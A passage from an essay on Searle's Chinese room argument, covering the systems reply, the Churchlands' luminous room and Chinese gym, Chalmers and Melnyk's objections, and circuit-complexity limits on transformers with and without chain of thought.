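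This is a good answer to what Searle actually wrote. Small systems do have many interpretations. The two-state machine that sorts strings into even and odd could equally be tracking a lamp. A system that can hold a long conversation has far fewer, unless we allow interpretations so complicated that they amount to writing a new text. So a defender of strong AI can say that the structure of the processing would make the thinking in the room Chinese, which removes Searle's inconsistency.

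McCarthy's evidence shows that an outsider could work out what the symbols mean, but it does not follow that axiom 3 is false. A coded letter may have exactly one solution, but the letter does not understand itself. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle made a similar point in 1980, when critics objected that the symbols in the room do have meanings because they are Chinese writing. He replied that writing has meaning only for the people who read it, whereas the meaning of a thought belongs to the thinker. Whether the symbols mean anything to the system is a further question. McCarthy calls it optional to say that the system "really has" its beliefs, and adds that we have no better grounds for crediting beliefs to each other.

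### The systems reply and the memorised rule book

Searle lists seven common objections to the Chinese room and answers the most popular one, the systems reply, at length. Its supporters argue that the person in the room does not understand Chinese, but the whole system of person, rule book and baskets of symbols does. They compare the person to a computer's central processor, which is only one part of the machine, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

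Searle finds this implausible, and he also thinks it fails on logical grounds, because neither the person nor the room as a whole can get from the symbols to their meanings. He imagines memorising the rule book and the contents of the baskets, doing all the calculations in his head, and working outdoors. Everything in the system is now inside him, but he still doesn't understand Chinese, so he concludes that the system doesn't either.

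Copeland objects to the logic of both versions. In the original version, Searle draws a conclusion about the room from a fact about the man, but what is true of a part need not be true of the whole. In a later example of Copeland's, which Damper quotes, a clerk may have no taxable assets in Japan even though his organisation has some. Damper complains that organisations can own things only because company law allows it, which makes them quite unlike the room. But the example still shows that this reasoning can lead from a true premise to a false conclusion, which is all it has to show.

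Copeland argues only that Searle's argument does not rule out the possibility that the room as a whole system understands Chinese. He does not claim that it does, and he thinks that Schank's story program, for one, understood nothing. He agrees with Searle that the systems reply begs the question if it simply asserts that the system understands.

If the man memorises the rule book, the system becomes part of him, whereas before he was part of the system. Searle's conclusion then depends on the principle that if a person cannot do something, no part of that person can do it. This is false as a general rule, since a hand can fit inside a jar that is too small for the whole person, but Searle needs it to hold for abilities such as understanding.

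Copeland tests this with a story in which fanatical AI researchers kidnap a man, strap him to a couch and wire up his head. They set up a program in a small area of his brain without harming his other abilities, and the program solves difficult formal problems. The man watches the problems and their solutions appear on a screen but understands none of it, and he cannot solve the problems himself even though part of him can.

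Searle might answer that the man can solve them without knowing it. But then neither the man's sincere denial nor Searle's own statement that he doesn't understand Chinese would be evidence, and Searle's argument needs that statement. Searle might instead say that understanding is a special case. Copeland replies that one could tell a similar story about any mental ability, as long as the part of the brain involved sends its answers straight to the outside world. He also notes that Searle doesn't object to saying that his own brain understands English.

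The kidnapping differs from Searle's example in an important way, because the victim's own thoughts play no part in solving the problems, whereas Searle would deliberately carry out every step of the Chinese program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that a person could carry out a procedure and produce understanding that didn't affect his own consciousness.

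McCarthy sees nothing strange in this, because computers often do something similar. They run one program, called an interpreter, to carry out the instructions of another. An interpreter may contain nothing about chess and still play a good game by following a chess program. McCarthy calls the man's ordinary personality Man1 and the personality that results from following the rules Man2. In his view, only Man2 knows Chinese.

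According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher David Cole supports this idea by considering what the conversation would be about. If someone asked Searle in Chinese how tall he is or what he had for breakfast, the answers would come from the program and its data, and would not describe Searle's height or breakfast. So if anybody understands the Chinese questions, it is somebody other than Searle, and we can learn nothing about that person from Searle's failure to understand them. Cole's argument does not show that such a person exists.

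The psychologist Stevan Harnad, who defends Searle's answer to the systems reply, calls such speculations ad hoc and says they show only that the Chinese room argument is not a proof. Damper remarks that Searle's opponents would be happy to agree. Searle had promised "a simple and decisive refutation" of strong AI, so he has to rule out a second mind, however unlikely it may seem.

Searle's confidence that he would not understand Chinese is also open to doubt. Hauser argues that nobody could carry out such a program in his head without making so many mistakes that it crashed or produced nonsense. This means that Searle is reporting what it would be like to do something far beyond human ability, though one can set this aside as a practical difficulty. Damper recalls learning his multiplication tables by rote as a child, and feeling that he understood multiplication better the more he used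 them to solve problems. But he had a teacher to help him, whereas Searle would not know that the symbols were questions.

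## The luminous room: the Churchlands' analogy with light

Searle, sitting in the Chinese room, finds no understanding of Chinese there and concludes that manipulating symbols can never be enough to produce it. The Churchlands think people have often gone wrong by reasoning this way. In the 18th century, the philosopher George Berkeley found it unintelligible that sound could be just compression waves in the air. The poets William Blake and Johann Wolfgang von Goethe could not conceive of light as small particles, and some people in the 20th century could not imagine that any arrangement of lifeless matter could be alive.

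These are all cases in which imagination misled people, so they cannot show how often it is reliable. The Churchlands rely mainly on a parody, an argument with the same structure as Searle's but a conclusion now known to be false. A parody can show that an argument fails even when people disagree about where it goes wrong. Paul Churchland admitted in the London Review of Books in 1994 that Searle's critics in AI had shown an "embarrassing lack of unanimity" on that question.

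### Searle's axioms beside the parody

| | Chinese room | Luminous room |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom 1 | Computer programs are formal (syntactic). | Electricity and magnetism are forces. |
| Axiom 2 | Human minds have mental contents (semantics). | The essential property of light is luminance. |
| Axiom 3 | Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantics. | Forces by themselves are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for luminance. |
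| Conclusion 1 | Programs are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for minds. | Electricity and magnetism are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for light. |

Searle supports his third axiom with a story, and the Churchlands respond with one of their own. It is set shortly after 1864, when the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light and electromagnetic waves are the same thing. A critic of Maxwell describes a man in a dark room holding a bar magnet or an electrically charged object. When the man pumps it up and down, it sends out electromagnetic waves, so by Maxwell's theory it ought to shine. But anyone who has played with magnets, the critic says, knows that the room stays pitch-black, and it is inconceivable that anyone could make real light just by moving forces around.

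The critic is wrong, because light does consist of electromagnetic waves. The parody's axiom 3 is false, even though the dark room makes it look obvious. The Churchlands think the Chinese room makes Searle's axiom 3 look obvious in the same way.

### Why the room stays dark

The length of a wave equals its speed divided by its frequency. Electromagnetic waves travel about 300,000 kilometres a second, so a man who moves a magnet up and down once a second makes waves about 300,000 kilometres long, roughly three quarters of the distance to the Moon. Orange light oscillates about 5 × 10¹⁴ times a second, and its waves are 600 billionths of a metre long. The Churchlands round the ratio of the two frequencies up to 10¹⁵.

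The eye cannot respond to such low-frequency waves, however strong they are. Light arrives in packets called photons, and a cell in the retina responds when a single photon has enough energy to change the shape of a pigment molecule. A photon's energy is proportional to its frequency, so a photon of orange light has 5 × 10¹⁴ times as much energy as a photon from the magnet. Stronger waves would contain more photons, but each would still have far too little energy.

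The waves are also extraordinarily faint. When a charged or magnetic object moves slowly, nearly all of the field around it simply moves to and fro with it, and almost no energy escapes. For a charged ball, the average power that escapes is:

power = q²A²(2πf)⁴ / (12πε₀c³)

Here q is the charge, A is how far the ball moves on either side of its midpoint, f is the frequency, c is the speed of light and ε₀ is a constant that reflects the strength of electric forces. Because the formula contains f⁴, halving the frequency cuts the radiated power to a sixteenth. Suppose the ball has a charge of one millionth of a coulomb, which is a lot of static electricity for something a person could hold, and the man moves it half a metre each way once a second. The formula gives about 4 × 10⁻²⁶ watts. The ball would take about three months to give off the energy of one photon of orange light. An ordinary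 bar magnet would give off far less.

The Churchlands write that the room "really is bathed in luminance" too feeble to notice. This overstates the case, because the escaping wave becomes distinct from the object's own field only tens of thousands of kilometres away. But they are right that the man produces waves of the same basic kind as light.

### What Maxwell could have answered

The Churchlands imagine Maxwell protesting that the man moves the magnet far too slowly. The critic answers that frequency is irrelevant, because the room contains everything Maxwell's theory requires for light. Searle similarly dismisses complaints that the Chinese room is slow, since a slow thinker should still be a thinker. Maxwell could then insist that the room is full of invisible light, but the Churchlands think people in the 1860s would have laughed at him.

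He would have to rely on three replies. The first is that axiom 3 is false, and that the critic begs the question by assuming it. The second is that the experiment in the dark room shows nothing about the nature of light. The third is that the only way to settle the matter is to keep investigating whether electromagnetic waves, under the right conditions, behave exactly as light does. The Churchlands recommend the same replies to defenders of classical AI.

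Some philosophers and psychologists have put more weight on the room's slowness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steven Pinker thinks it explains the illusion, because Searle slows computation until nobody thinks of it as understanding, just as the man in the luminous room slows electromagnetic waves until nobody sees them as light. Daniel Dennett goes further and treats speed as part of intelligence, since a creature that thinks too slowly to cope with its surroundings is not intelligent in practice. Tim Maudlin disagrees and thinks even an extremely slow system could meet every necessary condition for thinking.

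The analogy is weak here. Low-frequency waves are invisible because they differ physically from visible light, but a slow run of a program goes through the same steps as a fast one and ends with the same answer. Adherents of strong AI say that the right program is enough for a mind, so they would have to add a condition about speed before they could blame a lack of understanding on the room's slowness.

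### What settled the question about light

The real Maxwell had a better answer than any of these. His theory predicted the speed of electromagnetic waves from measurements that had nothing to do with light. In modern notation, the prediction is:

speed = 1 / √(ε₀μ₀)

Physicists can work out ε₀ from the forces between electric charges and μ₀ from the forces between electric currents. In standard units they are about 8.85 × 10⁻¹² and 1.26 × 10⁻⁶, which gives a speed of 3.0 × 10⁸ metres a second. Maxwell used electrical measurements by Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch, which gave about 311,000 kilometres a second. Hippolyte Fizeau had measured the speed of light itself at about 315,000 kilometres a second, and Léon Foucault at about 298,000. It would have been a remarkable coincidence if light and electromagnetic waves were different things that travelled at the same speed.

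In 1887 and 1888 the German physicist Heinrich Hertz produced electromagnetic waves in his laboratory. He used sparks to set up rapid electrical oscillations in a pair of conductors, and a loop of wire some distance away sparked across a tiny gap in response. Hertz reflected the waves off sheets of metal, bent them with a large prism made of pitch, and showed with a grid of wires that they were polarised, as light can be. He found that they travelled at roughly the speed of light by combining their wavelength with their calculated frequency.

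Even Hertz's shortest waves were about 60 centimetres long, a million times longer than those of visible light, so nobody could see them. He succeeded because he had a detector other than the human eye, and because physicists already knew enough about how light behaves to check whether his waves did the same.

Nobody had a detector for understanding comparable to Hertz's loop of wire. Searle and the Churchlands both reject the Turing test, so they would not accept good conversation as proof. The Churchlands hope that neuroscience will lead to a theory of meaning, which would have to cover animals as well as people. For example, a mound of fresh dirt means a gopher to a coyote, and a certain kind of echo means a moth to a bat. They think such a theory might overturn the intuitions Searle relies on. Their hope is reasonable, but classical AI had no supporting evidence as striking as Maxwell's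 predicted speed.

### A bad argument for a verdict they accept

The Churchlands agree with Searle that the Chinese room does not understand Chinese, and they aim the parody only at his argument for that conclusion. It therefore fits the systems reply better than their own position. The man with the magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, so Maxwell would be right to keep defending his theory. The closest equivalent would be to insist that the Chinese room does understand Chinese, however it looks from inside. The Churchlands call replies of this sort good, but only because the people who give them refuse to accept axiom 3.

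The parody gives no reason to think that Searle's axiom 3 is false. Suppose one of Maxwell's contemporaries had proposed that light consists of rapid changes in gravity. A critic could have waved a lead weight in a dark room, seen nothing and concluded that gravity is not sufficient for light. This argument is just as bad as the one about the magnet, but its conclusion is true. The darkness of the room is no evidence either way. If the Chinese room is similar, Searle's failure to find understanding there does not support axiom 3, but the axiom might still be true. The philosopher Tim Crane takes roughly this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his discussion of the luminous room agrees that Searle begs the question, but he thinks Searle's assumption is correct.

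### Searle's dilemma

Searle replies that the two cases differ. The explanation of light as electromagnetic waves is about physical causes "right down to the ground", and physicists could do experiments to discover effects of these waves that people might not yet know about. Searle thinks nobody needs to wait for similar research on 0s and 1s, because they have no physical effects. The only properties of 0s and 1s that matter to a program are abstract and already well known.

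Searle puts this to the Churchlands as a dilemma. If by syntax they mean something purely abstract, a kind of mathematics, then it has no causal powers and cannot produce meaning in the way that oscillating forces produce light. They might instead mean the hardware that runs the program. Hardware does have causal powers, and Searle mentions that his own computers give off heat, hum and sometimes make crunching sounds. But if a computer gave off consciousness in the same way, the machine's physics would be producing it, and adherents of strong AI hold that the physics is irrelevant.

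Searle also complains that the Churchlands mistake strong AI for the weaker claim that computers might turn out to think. This complaint is less convincing, because Maxwell's hypothesis was just as strong as strong AI. If light is a certain kind of electromagnetic wave, then any wave of that kind must be light, but people still had to do research to find out whether the hypothesis was true.

The dilemma is a better argument because it identifies a real difference between light and the mind as strong AI conceives it. Light is a particular physical phenomenon, and a computer that solves Maxwell's equations does not light up the room. Supporters of strong AI believe a mind is a pattern that can occur in any suitable material, and the history of light does not show whether that is possible.

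### Recipes and cakes

In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), the philosopher David Chalmers avoids both sides of the dilemma. A program by itself is abstract and does nothing, but a running program is a physical process in which some states cause others. If someone uses electrical switches to build the machine that sorts strings into even and odd, one arrangement of the switches causes the next. If a clerk follows the same rules with a pencil, the causes are different but form the same pattern.

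Adherents of strong AI can say that this pattern of causes must exist physically but that it makes no difference whether switches or a clerk provide it. Searle grants part of what they need, namely that symbols have "the power to cause the next step" while the machine is running.

Chalmers makes the point with his own parody, which argues that nobody can make a cake by following a recipe, because recipes are syntactic, cakes are crumbly, and syntax is not enough to make something crumbly. The premises are true of the written recipe, but the conclusion is about the result of following it. Chalmers thinks Searle makes the same jump from the program to the machine that runs it. Chalmers also applies this to the Chinese room, imagining a version in which the program copies a brain neuron by neuron, with a slip of paper for each neuron. The slips affect one another in the same pattern as the neurons,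 and the man only helps them do so.

Searle could reply that cakes support his view. A recipe calls for flour, butter and a hot oven, and the cake is crumbly because of how these act on each other. Following the same steps with sand would not produce a cake. But a program can run on any material stable enough to carry it, so it leaves out the physical interactions that make a recipe work.

This is a strong reply, and Chalmers accepts much of it. He agrees that simulated heat is not hot and that a simulated hurricane makes nobody wet. But he points out that some properties do not depend on what a system is made of, only on how its parts affect one another. For instance, a simulation of a system with a causal loop contains a real causal loop. The recipe parody cannot show whether a mind is more like a loop or like heat. For that, Chalmers relies on a separate argument, in which he imagines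 replacing a person's neurons one at a time.

Searle could instead reply that axiom 3 is a logical truth, as he also says in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, another 1990 paper. But the text of a recipe is just as plainly not crumbly, and following it can still produce a crumbly cake. He could add that even a running program is syntactic, because only the formal properties of its states determine what happens next. Chalmers thinks axiom 3 would then lose its plausibility. It is easy to believe that marks on paper have no meaning of their own, but much harder to be sure that no physical process with a formal description could have any.

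### Melnyk's objection to axiom 1

Andrew Melnyk (1996), in *Searle's Abstract Argument Against Strong AI*, attacks axiom 1 rather than axiom 3, which he finds very plausible. He notes that someone could learn all of Russian grammar without knowing what any word means. Logic students can also give the letters in a formula any meaning without changing the rules for using them, so the rules cannot determine the meanings.

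Melnyk then concludes that Searle must be assuming a simple account of what it is to run a program. On this account, a program is a set of rules for moving between states. A machine runs the program if its physical states match the program's states one to one, and if it moves, or would move, between them exactly as the rules require. Programmers can therefore only relate a machine's internal states to one another, which is why axiom 1 seems true. If axiom 3 is also true, no such relations can guarantee that any of these states is a thought about, say, Vienna.

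However, Melnyk suggests that running a program could also require some of the machine's states to depend in a particular way on things outside it. For example, one input state might have to respond to red objects and another to round ones. Running the program would then involve relations between symbols and the world, while axiom 3 covers only relations among symbols. Searle would need a stronger axiom, that symbols cannot get meaning even from their relations to things in the world. The examples of Russian grammar and logic do not support this stronger axiom, because in both the symbols are related only to each other.

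Searle had answered a similar proposal in 1980, when critics suggested putting the computer inside a robot with cameras. He replied that the cameras would only give the man in the room more symbols he could not understand. Melnyk points out that this reply relies on the same disputed intuition as the original story. Searle also argued that the critics had conceded his point by requiring more than running a program. Under Melnyk's definition, the connection to the world is part of running the program, so the critics concede nothing by requiring it.

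Melnyk thinks his definition has an advantage, because the one he attributes to Searle makes it far too easy to run a program. Searle remarked that, on the standard definition, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, since some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He came to think that something runs a program only relative to an observer, which would leave Chalmers with no definite pattern of causes to appeal to. Melnyk sees the wall as a reason to adopt a stricter definition. He says that to make sense of a wall running WordStar, we have to imagine connecting it to something like a keyboard and a printer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other critics reply that the wall does not run WordStar, because it would not go through the right states if conditions were different.

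Under Melnyk's definition, two computers with the same chips, code and internal activity could run different programs because one has a camera and the other a microphone. Few programmers would describe them that way. Searle could fairly say that Melnyk has changed the meaning of "program", and that a program in the usual sense is still not enough for a mind.

Melnyk accepts that if programs are what Searle takes them to be, no program can guarantee a mind. He claims only that Searle has given no good reason to prefer that definition, and so has not refuted every version of strong AI. Melnyk's concession also sets him apart from Chalmers, who thinks the right pattern of causes inside a machine is enough for a mind. Melnyk thinks a pattern of internal states is still only syntax, even if the states cause one another, and that a machine may need some connection to Vienna to think about it.

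## Parallel and serial machines, and the Chinese gym

The Churchlands also give Searle an answer that does not depend on axiom 3. They say that neural networks do not basically work by manipulating symbols according to rules, so his argument would not apply to them even if it were sound. Searle replies that a serial machine, which does one thing at a time, can compute anything a parallel machine can, so working in parallel makes no difference. He also describes a Chinese gym, in which a hall full of people act out a neural network and nobody understands Chinese.

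### The same sums, one at a time

A serial machine can simulate a parallel one by calculating the activity of one unit at a time. For the small network trained earlier, a man with a pencil could work out one hidden unit's activity, write it down, work out the other's, and then use both numbers to find the output. With enough time and paper, he could do the same for a network with millions of units. Searle points out that researchers usually ran their networks on serial computers.

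The man in the Chinese room could follow the rules for such a network and give the same answers. Searle concludes that if doing the computations is not enough for the man to understand Chinese, it is not enough for the network either.

Searle is right that serial and parallel machines can compute the same functions, but this means only that they can produce the same outputs from the same inputs. They can still differ in how long they take, how they organise the work and what physically happens inside them. For a string of about a million characters, the Turing machine that sorts strings into even and odd needs about a million moves, while the tree of small units needs 20 layers.

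So the argument works against anyone who thinks that having a mind only requires computing the right function, but the Churchlands think it also matters how a machine arrives at its answers.

Searle could strengthen his argument, though. The man with the pencil works out the activity of every unit, so his calculation follows the network's organisation as well as reaching its answers. He leaves out the physical network, whose units all act at once. Searle can fairly ask why acting at once should make the difference between understanding and not understanding, when the main advantage the Churchlands claim for simultaneous action is speed.

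### How long a layered network takes

Churchland and Churchland say that a network's speed does not depend on the number of units in each layer or on the complexity of the function the network computes. They write that "the computation time would be exactly the same" whether each layer had four units or a hundred million, and whether the network was adding one-digit numbers or solving differential equations.

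This is true of a network with a fixed number of layers, as long as each unit can add up all its inputs in one step. Such a network can also tell whether an odd number of its inputs are 1. It can do this with as many hidden units as inputs. The first hidden unit comes on if at least one input is 1, the second if at least two are, and so on. Their weights to the output unit alternate between +1 and −1. If three inputs are 1, the first three hidden units come on, and the output unit receives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, which means "odd". If four inputs are 1, it receives 0. The process takes only two steps, even with a million inputs.

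Other functions require more units or more time. A single hidden layer can compute any function of on-off inputs if it has a separate unit for every possible pattern of inputs. But 300 inputs have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A network of reasonable size may need extra layers instead, and each layer takes time. Real neurons also have a limited number of connections. If each one receives signals from 1,000 others, combining signals from a hundred million neurons takes at least three layers.

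Complexity theorists use the name TC⁰ for the problems that networks of this general kind can solve. Each unit checks whether at least, or at most, a certain number of its inputs are 1. The number of layers does not depend on the input's length, and the number of units grows no faster than a fixed power of that length, such as its square or cube. The network that distinguishes odd from even meets these conditions.

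In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ in a single pass, assuming that the number of bits in each of its internal numbers grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. A transformer processes all its tokens in parallel within each layer, and it has the same number of layers however long the text is. This makes it quick to train on enormous amounts of text but limits what it can work out in one pass. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than any practical model uses.

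One problem that a transformer seems unable to solve is deciding whether a collection of facts and rules of the form "if A and B, then C" contains a contradiction. The obvious method is to draw conclusions one at a time, since each may depend on earlier ones, but a long enough chain of conclusions has more steps than the transformer has layers.

This result concerns exact answers to sufficiently long problems, so a transformer might still solve all the short ones. It also assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Most researchers believe this, but nobody had proved it when Merrill and Sabharwal wrote. If TC⁰ and P were equal, transformers would still be confined to TC⁰, but TC⁰ would include the problem about rules.

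At least one limit does not depend on such an assumption. Eric Allender showed in 1999 that the permanent, a sum calculated from a table of numbers, lies outside a stricter version of TC⁰, as Merrill and Sabharwal mention. Later proofs place transformers within that version. *Ceiling of a Task* (September 2026) still starts from the general result, and *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (October 2026) restates it.

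A transformer can do much more if it writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Each token it writes gives it another pass through all the layers. To classify a string as even or odd, it could write A, B, A, B, A, just as the Turing machine moves between its two states. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), proofs in this area typically use the written tokens to keep track of a Turing machine's state and tape.

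Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this adds in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). If the number of written steps can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) summarises how transformers compare with Turing machines. A transformer can do in about r written steps whatever a Turing machine does in r moves. A Turing machine can simulate a transformer that writes r tokens after an input of length n in roughly r² + n² moves.

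*Looped Transformers* (2026) explains that a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC⁰ even if it has many blank tokens as scratch space. Repeating the same layers more times for longer inputs can take it beyond TC⁰, because it then performs more steps in a row.

The Churchlands' claim about time was therefore too strong. A network with a fixed number of layers takes the same time for every function it computes, but many functions would require an impossibly large network or more steps. Part of the correction is in their article, where they say that brains are bad at long repeated calculations and describe connections that carry signals back to earlier groups of neurons. These connections let a brain keep processing the same information for as long as it needs.

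None of this undermines Searle's point about equivalence. In a single pass, a layered network of practical size computes fewer functions than a serial machine. It makes up the difference by working serially, and where it has an advantage, that advantage is speed.

### Dennett on speed

In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) holds that speed is part of intelligence. He imagines two machines that run the same program, one a million times slower because it is made of beer cans tied together with string. They compute the same function, but only the fast one can steer a body through the real world. Dennett thinks we may call the fast machine a mind and deny that the slow one is.

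Dennett doubted that serial machines could ever be fast enough. He cited an estimate by Sejnowski that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, 100,000 times as many as the parallel computers of the day. A single AI chip now does roughly 10¹⁵ simple arithmetic operations a second, although nobody knows whether the estimate is a fair measure of what a brain does. Dennett also speculated that neurons might use individual molecules to compute, in which case perhaps only living tissue could be fast enough. He thought this unlikely, but was still ready to bet that any robot as quick-witted as C-3PO from *Star Wars* would have an organic brain.

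Dennett considers all this compatible with strong AI, provided the right program runs fast enough to deal with the world. He does not think a mind appears at a particular speed. The slow machine would cope just as well as the fast one if everything around it slowed down by the same amount.

This makes speed less relevant to the Chinese room than to a robot. The people outside the room pass in questions and could wait patiently for the answers. Dennett's argument explains why a brain needs to be parallel for its owner to escape a predator, but it gives much less reason to think that someone who answers letters slowly doesn't understand them.

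Searle rejects the argument for a different reason. In a 1995 exchange in The New York Review of Books, he objects that Dennett assumes anything that behaves as if it had mental states must have them. The Chinese room was meant to challenge this assumption, so Dennett cannot rely on it in his reply.

### A hall full of people

Searle uses the Chinese gym to argue against connectionism. He imagines a hall full of men who speak only English and who do the work of a network's units and connections. With the right adjustments, they could give correct answers to Chinese questions. Searle says that the system as a whole would still have no way to learn what the Chinese words mean.

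In Copeland's account of how this might work, the people hand each other plastic tokens, green for an excitatory connection and red for an inhibitory one, and the number of tokens represents the weight. Each person has a list of whom to give tokens to and how many to give. To train the network, somebody shouts out changes to the lists.

Other writers had already used crowds in this way. In Anatoly Dneprov's story "The Game", published in the Soviet Union in 1961, a professor invites 1,400 young mathematicians to a stadium. For several hours they receive binary numbers, do small calculations and pass on the results without knowing why. The next day, he tells them that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian, though nobody there knows Portuguese. They had acted as the parts of a Soviet computer called Ural. An English translation appears in hardproblem.ru's *A Russian Chinese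 Room story antedating Searle's 1980 discussion* (2018).

The professor concludes that machines do not think. A student objects that nobody expects a single neuron to have thoughts, because many neurons produce a thought together. The professor asks whether the air in the stadium was full of "machine superthoughts", and the student sits down. The Churchlands make the same objection to Searle 29 years later.

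Dneprov's crowd acts out a conventional computer, so when one bored student leaves early, the last word of the translation comes out as nonsense. If the crowd had acted out a network like NETtalk, her absence would probably have made little difference to the output.

In *The China Brain*, Block (1978) imagines that the government of China gives each of a billion people a two-way radio and has them control an artificial body for an hour. Satellites display a letter for the system's current state, and each person follows a very simple instruction. For example, if the letter is G and a particular input arrives, one person presses a certain button and changes the letter to M. Together they carry out a table of rules that also describes a human mind.

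Block is arguing against functionalism, which implies that this system would have the same mental states as the person it copies. He doubts that it would feel anything at all. He admits that a lump of grey matter does not seem likely to have feelings either, but we know from our own case that brains have them, and we have no such knowledge about crowds with radios. This is a fair reason to be more confident that brains have feelings than that crowds do, but it is not evidence that the crowd feels nothing.

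Searle made a similar argument in 1980, some years before connectionism became popular, with one man instead of a crowd. Some critics had suggested a program that simulated a Chinese speaker's brain neuron by neuron, perhaps with many processes running in parallel. Searle replied by imagining a man who opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes, where each connection stands for a synapse, the junction between two neurons. The right Chinese answers come out, but Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand them.

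### How big the gym would have to be

The Churchlands find the gym less convincing than the room. They say it does not matter that nobody in the gym understands Chinese, because no neuron in a person's brain understands English either.

The Churchlands also object that the gym is too small. They estimate that the human brain has 10¹¹ neurons, with an average of at least 10³ connections each. To simulate it, Searle would need one person for each neuron and a "fleet-footed child" for each connection, or at least 10¹⁴ people, the populations of more than 10,000 Earths.

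These figures are still roughly right. Researchers now estimate that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, slightly fewer than the Churchlands thought, and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. With a world population of a little over 8 billion, the gym would need the populations of between 12,000 and 120,000 Earths. But nearly all of these people are the children who run between the neurons. In Copeland's version, each person has a list and hands out the tokens, so 86 billion people, or the populations of about ten Earths, would be enough. Searle also asked only for a network that could answer questions in Chinese, which might be much smaller than a brain.

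By the same numbers, parallel processing saves a great deal of time. If each person needs an hour to add up 1,000 incoming signals, the gym would take about four days to complete the 100 or so steps that a brain can fit into half a second. One man doing all the additions alone would need about a billion years.

Churchland and Churchland had made a similar complaint about Block's story. According to Sayan's *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (1987), they calculated that it would need at least 10 to the power of 30 million people, so nobody could have reliable intuitions about it. Sayan replies that they had wrongly assigned a separate person to every possible combination of input and internal state. A hundred million on-off input lines can carry about 10 to the power of 30 million different patterns, but assigning one person to each line takes only a hundred million people.

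People have never experienced anything like a system on this scale, so their sense of whether it understands is poor evidence. The Churchlands go further and say that if the gym copied all the brain's pathways faithfully, it might be a slow and peculiar brain, and we should assume by default that it would think. They add that this is not guaranteed, because their theory of how brains work may be wrong.

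Searle accepts that a large system might have mental features that its parts lack, but says that this would have "nothing to do with computation". In *The Failures of Computationalism* (1993), he explains that neurons cause consciousness in much the same way that the behavior of water molecules makes water liquid, although no single molecule is liquid. Searle argues that supporters of strong AI cannot use this example, because they do not treat thinking as a further effect that the program causes. The Churchlands can use it more easily, because they need only say that the right network would have a mind, and the people in the gym do affect each other.

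### What a simulation can show

Copeland thinks the gym argument contains two bad inferences. The first is that the gym as a whole doesn't understand Chinese because none of the people in it do, just as the Chinese room argument inferred that the room doesn't understand Chinese because the man doesn't. The second is that the network the gym is simulating doesn't understand Chinese because the gym doesn't.

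Searle warns against confusing a simulation with the real thing. Nobody could drive a car by running a computer simulation of burning petrol, so he sees no reason why a simulated mind should think. Copeland points out that this reasoning also undermines Searle's gym argument. It would be absurd to conclude from the simulation's failure to drive a car that burning petrol cannot drive one either. In the same way, the gym might fail to understand Chinese even if the network it simulates understands it.

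The original Chinese room does not have this problem, because a man who follows rules for symbols is actually manipulating symbols, not simulating something that does. Copeland thinks networks are different because most of them do not compute with symbols, so a man who works through a network on paper is only simulating it.

Copeland accepts one important exception. If understanding is a kind of computation, then an exact enough simulation of a system that understands must also understand, because an exact simulation of a computation is that computation. He replies that people passing tokens around could never exactly simulate a large enough network, and that if Searle insists they could, Searle is describing a world so different from ours that we should not trust our intuitions about it.

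This reply is weaker for the networks that existed in 1990. NETtalk was an ordinary program, and a man could in principle have carried out all its instructions. He would have done everything NETtalk did, so there was no separate network whose work he would have failed to reproduce. Copeland's objection is stronger for a network built as a physical device.

This objection to the Chinese gym has still more force for a brain. People could in principle act out a brain's neurons, just as they could a network's units, and Searle would say that they understood nothing. If their lack of understanding showed that the network understood nothing, it would show the same about the brain. Searle can avoid this result because he thinks brains understand through physical powers that the people lack. But then his argument applies to a network only if the network is supposed to understand just because of what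 it computes. Some connectionists do believe that, but a network made of real, interacting parts could have other relevant powers.

### Three kinds of network

Harnad separates three things people might mean when they say a neural network could have a mind. They may mean a *simulated* network like NETtalk, which is a program running on a serial computer. They may mean a physical network that *implements* a symbol system, in which case its abilities come from the symbol system and the network is just another medium for running it. Or they may mean a *truly parallel* network, whose abilities depend on many connected physical parts acting at the same time.

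Strong AI gives no special role to the medium, so using a network as hardware for symbols does not help answer Searle. To compare the other two, Harnad imagines three rooms that all pass the Turing test in Chinese. One contains a truly parallel network, another contains a computer simulating that network, and in the third Searle carries out the simulation by hand. Harnad accepts the original Chinese room argument, so he is satisfied that Searle understands no Chinese. Because the systems in all three rooms go through matching states, he concludes that the computer does not understand it either. The parallel network could be an exception only if parallelism itself were essential to a mind, and Harnad sees no more reason to believe this than to believe that silicon is essential.

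This version of the serial-parallel argument is better than Searle's own because the rooms match in their internal states as well as their answers. It still relies on the claim that nothing in Searle's room understands Chinese, which supporters of the systems reply deny.

Harnad, however, rejects the Chinese gym argument. In the Chinese room, Searle can memorise the rules and become the whole system, so Harnad thinks Searle's report that he understands nothing counts as evidence. Nobody can become the whole gym, so Searle can only look at it and find it incredible that it should understand. Harnad says one could say the same about a lump of neurons.

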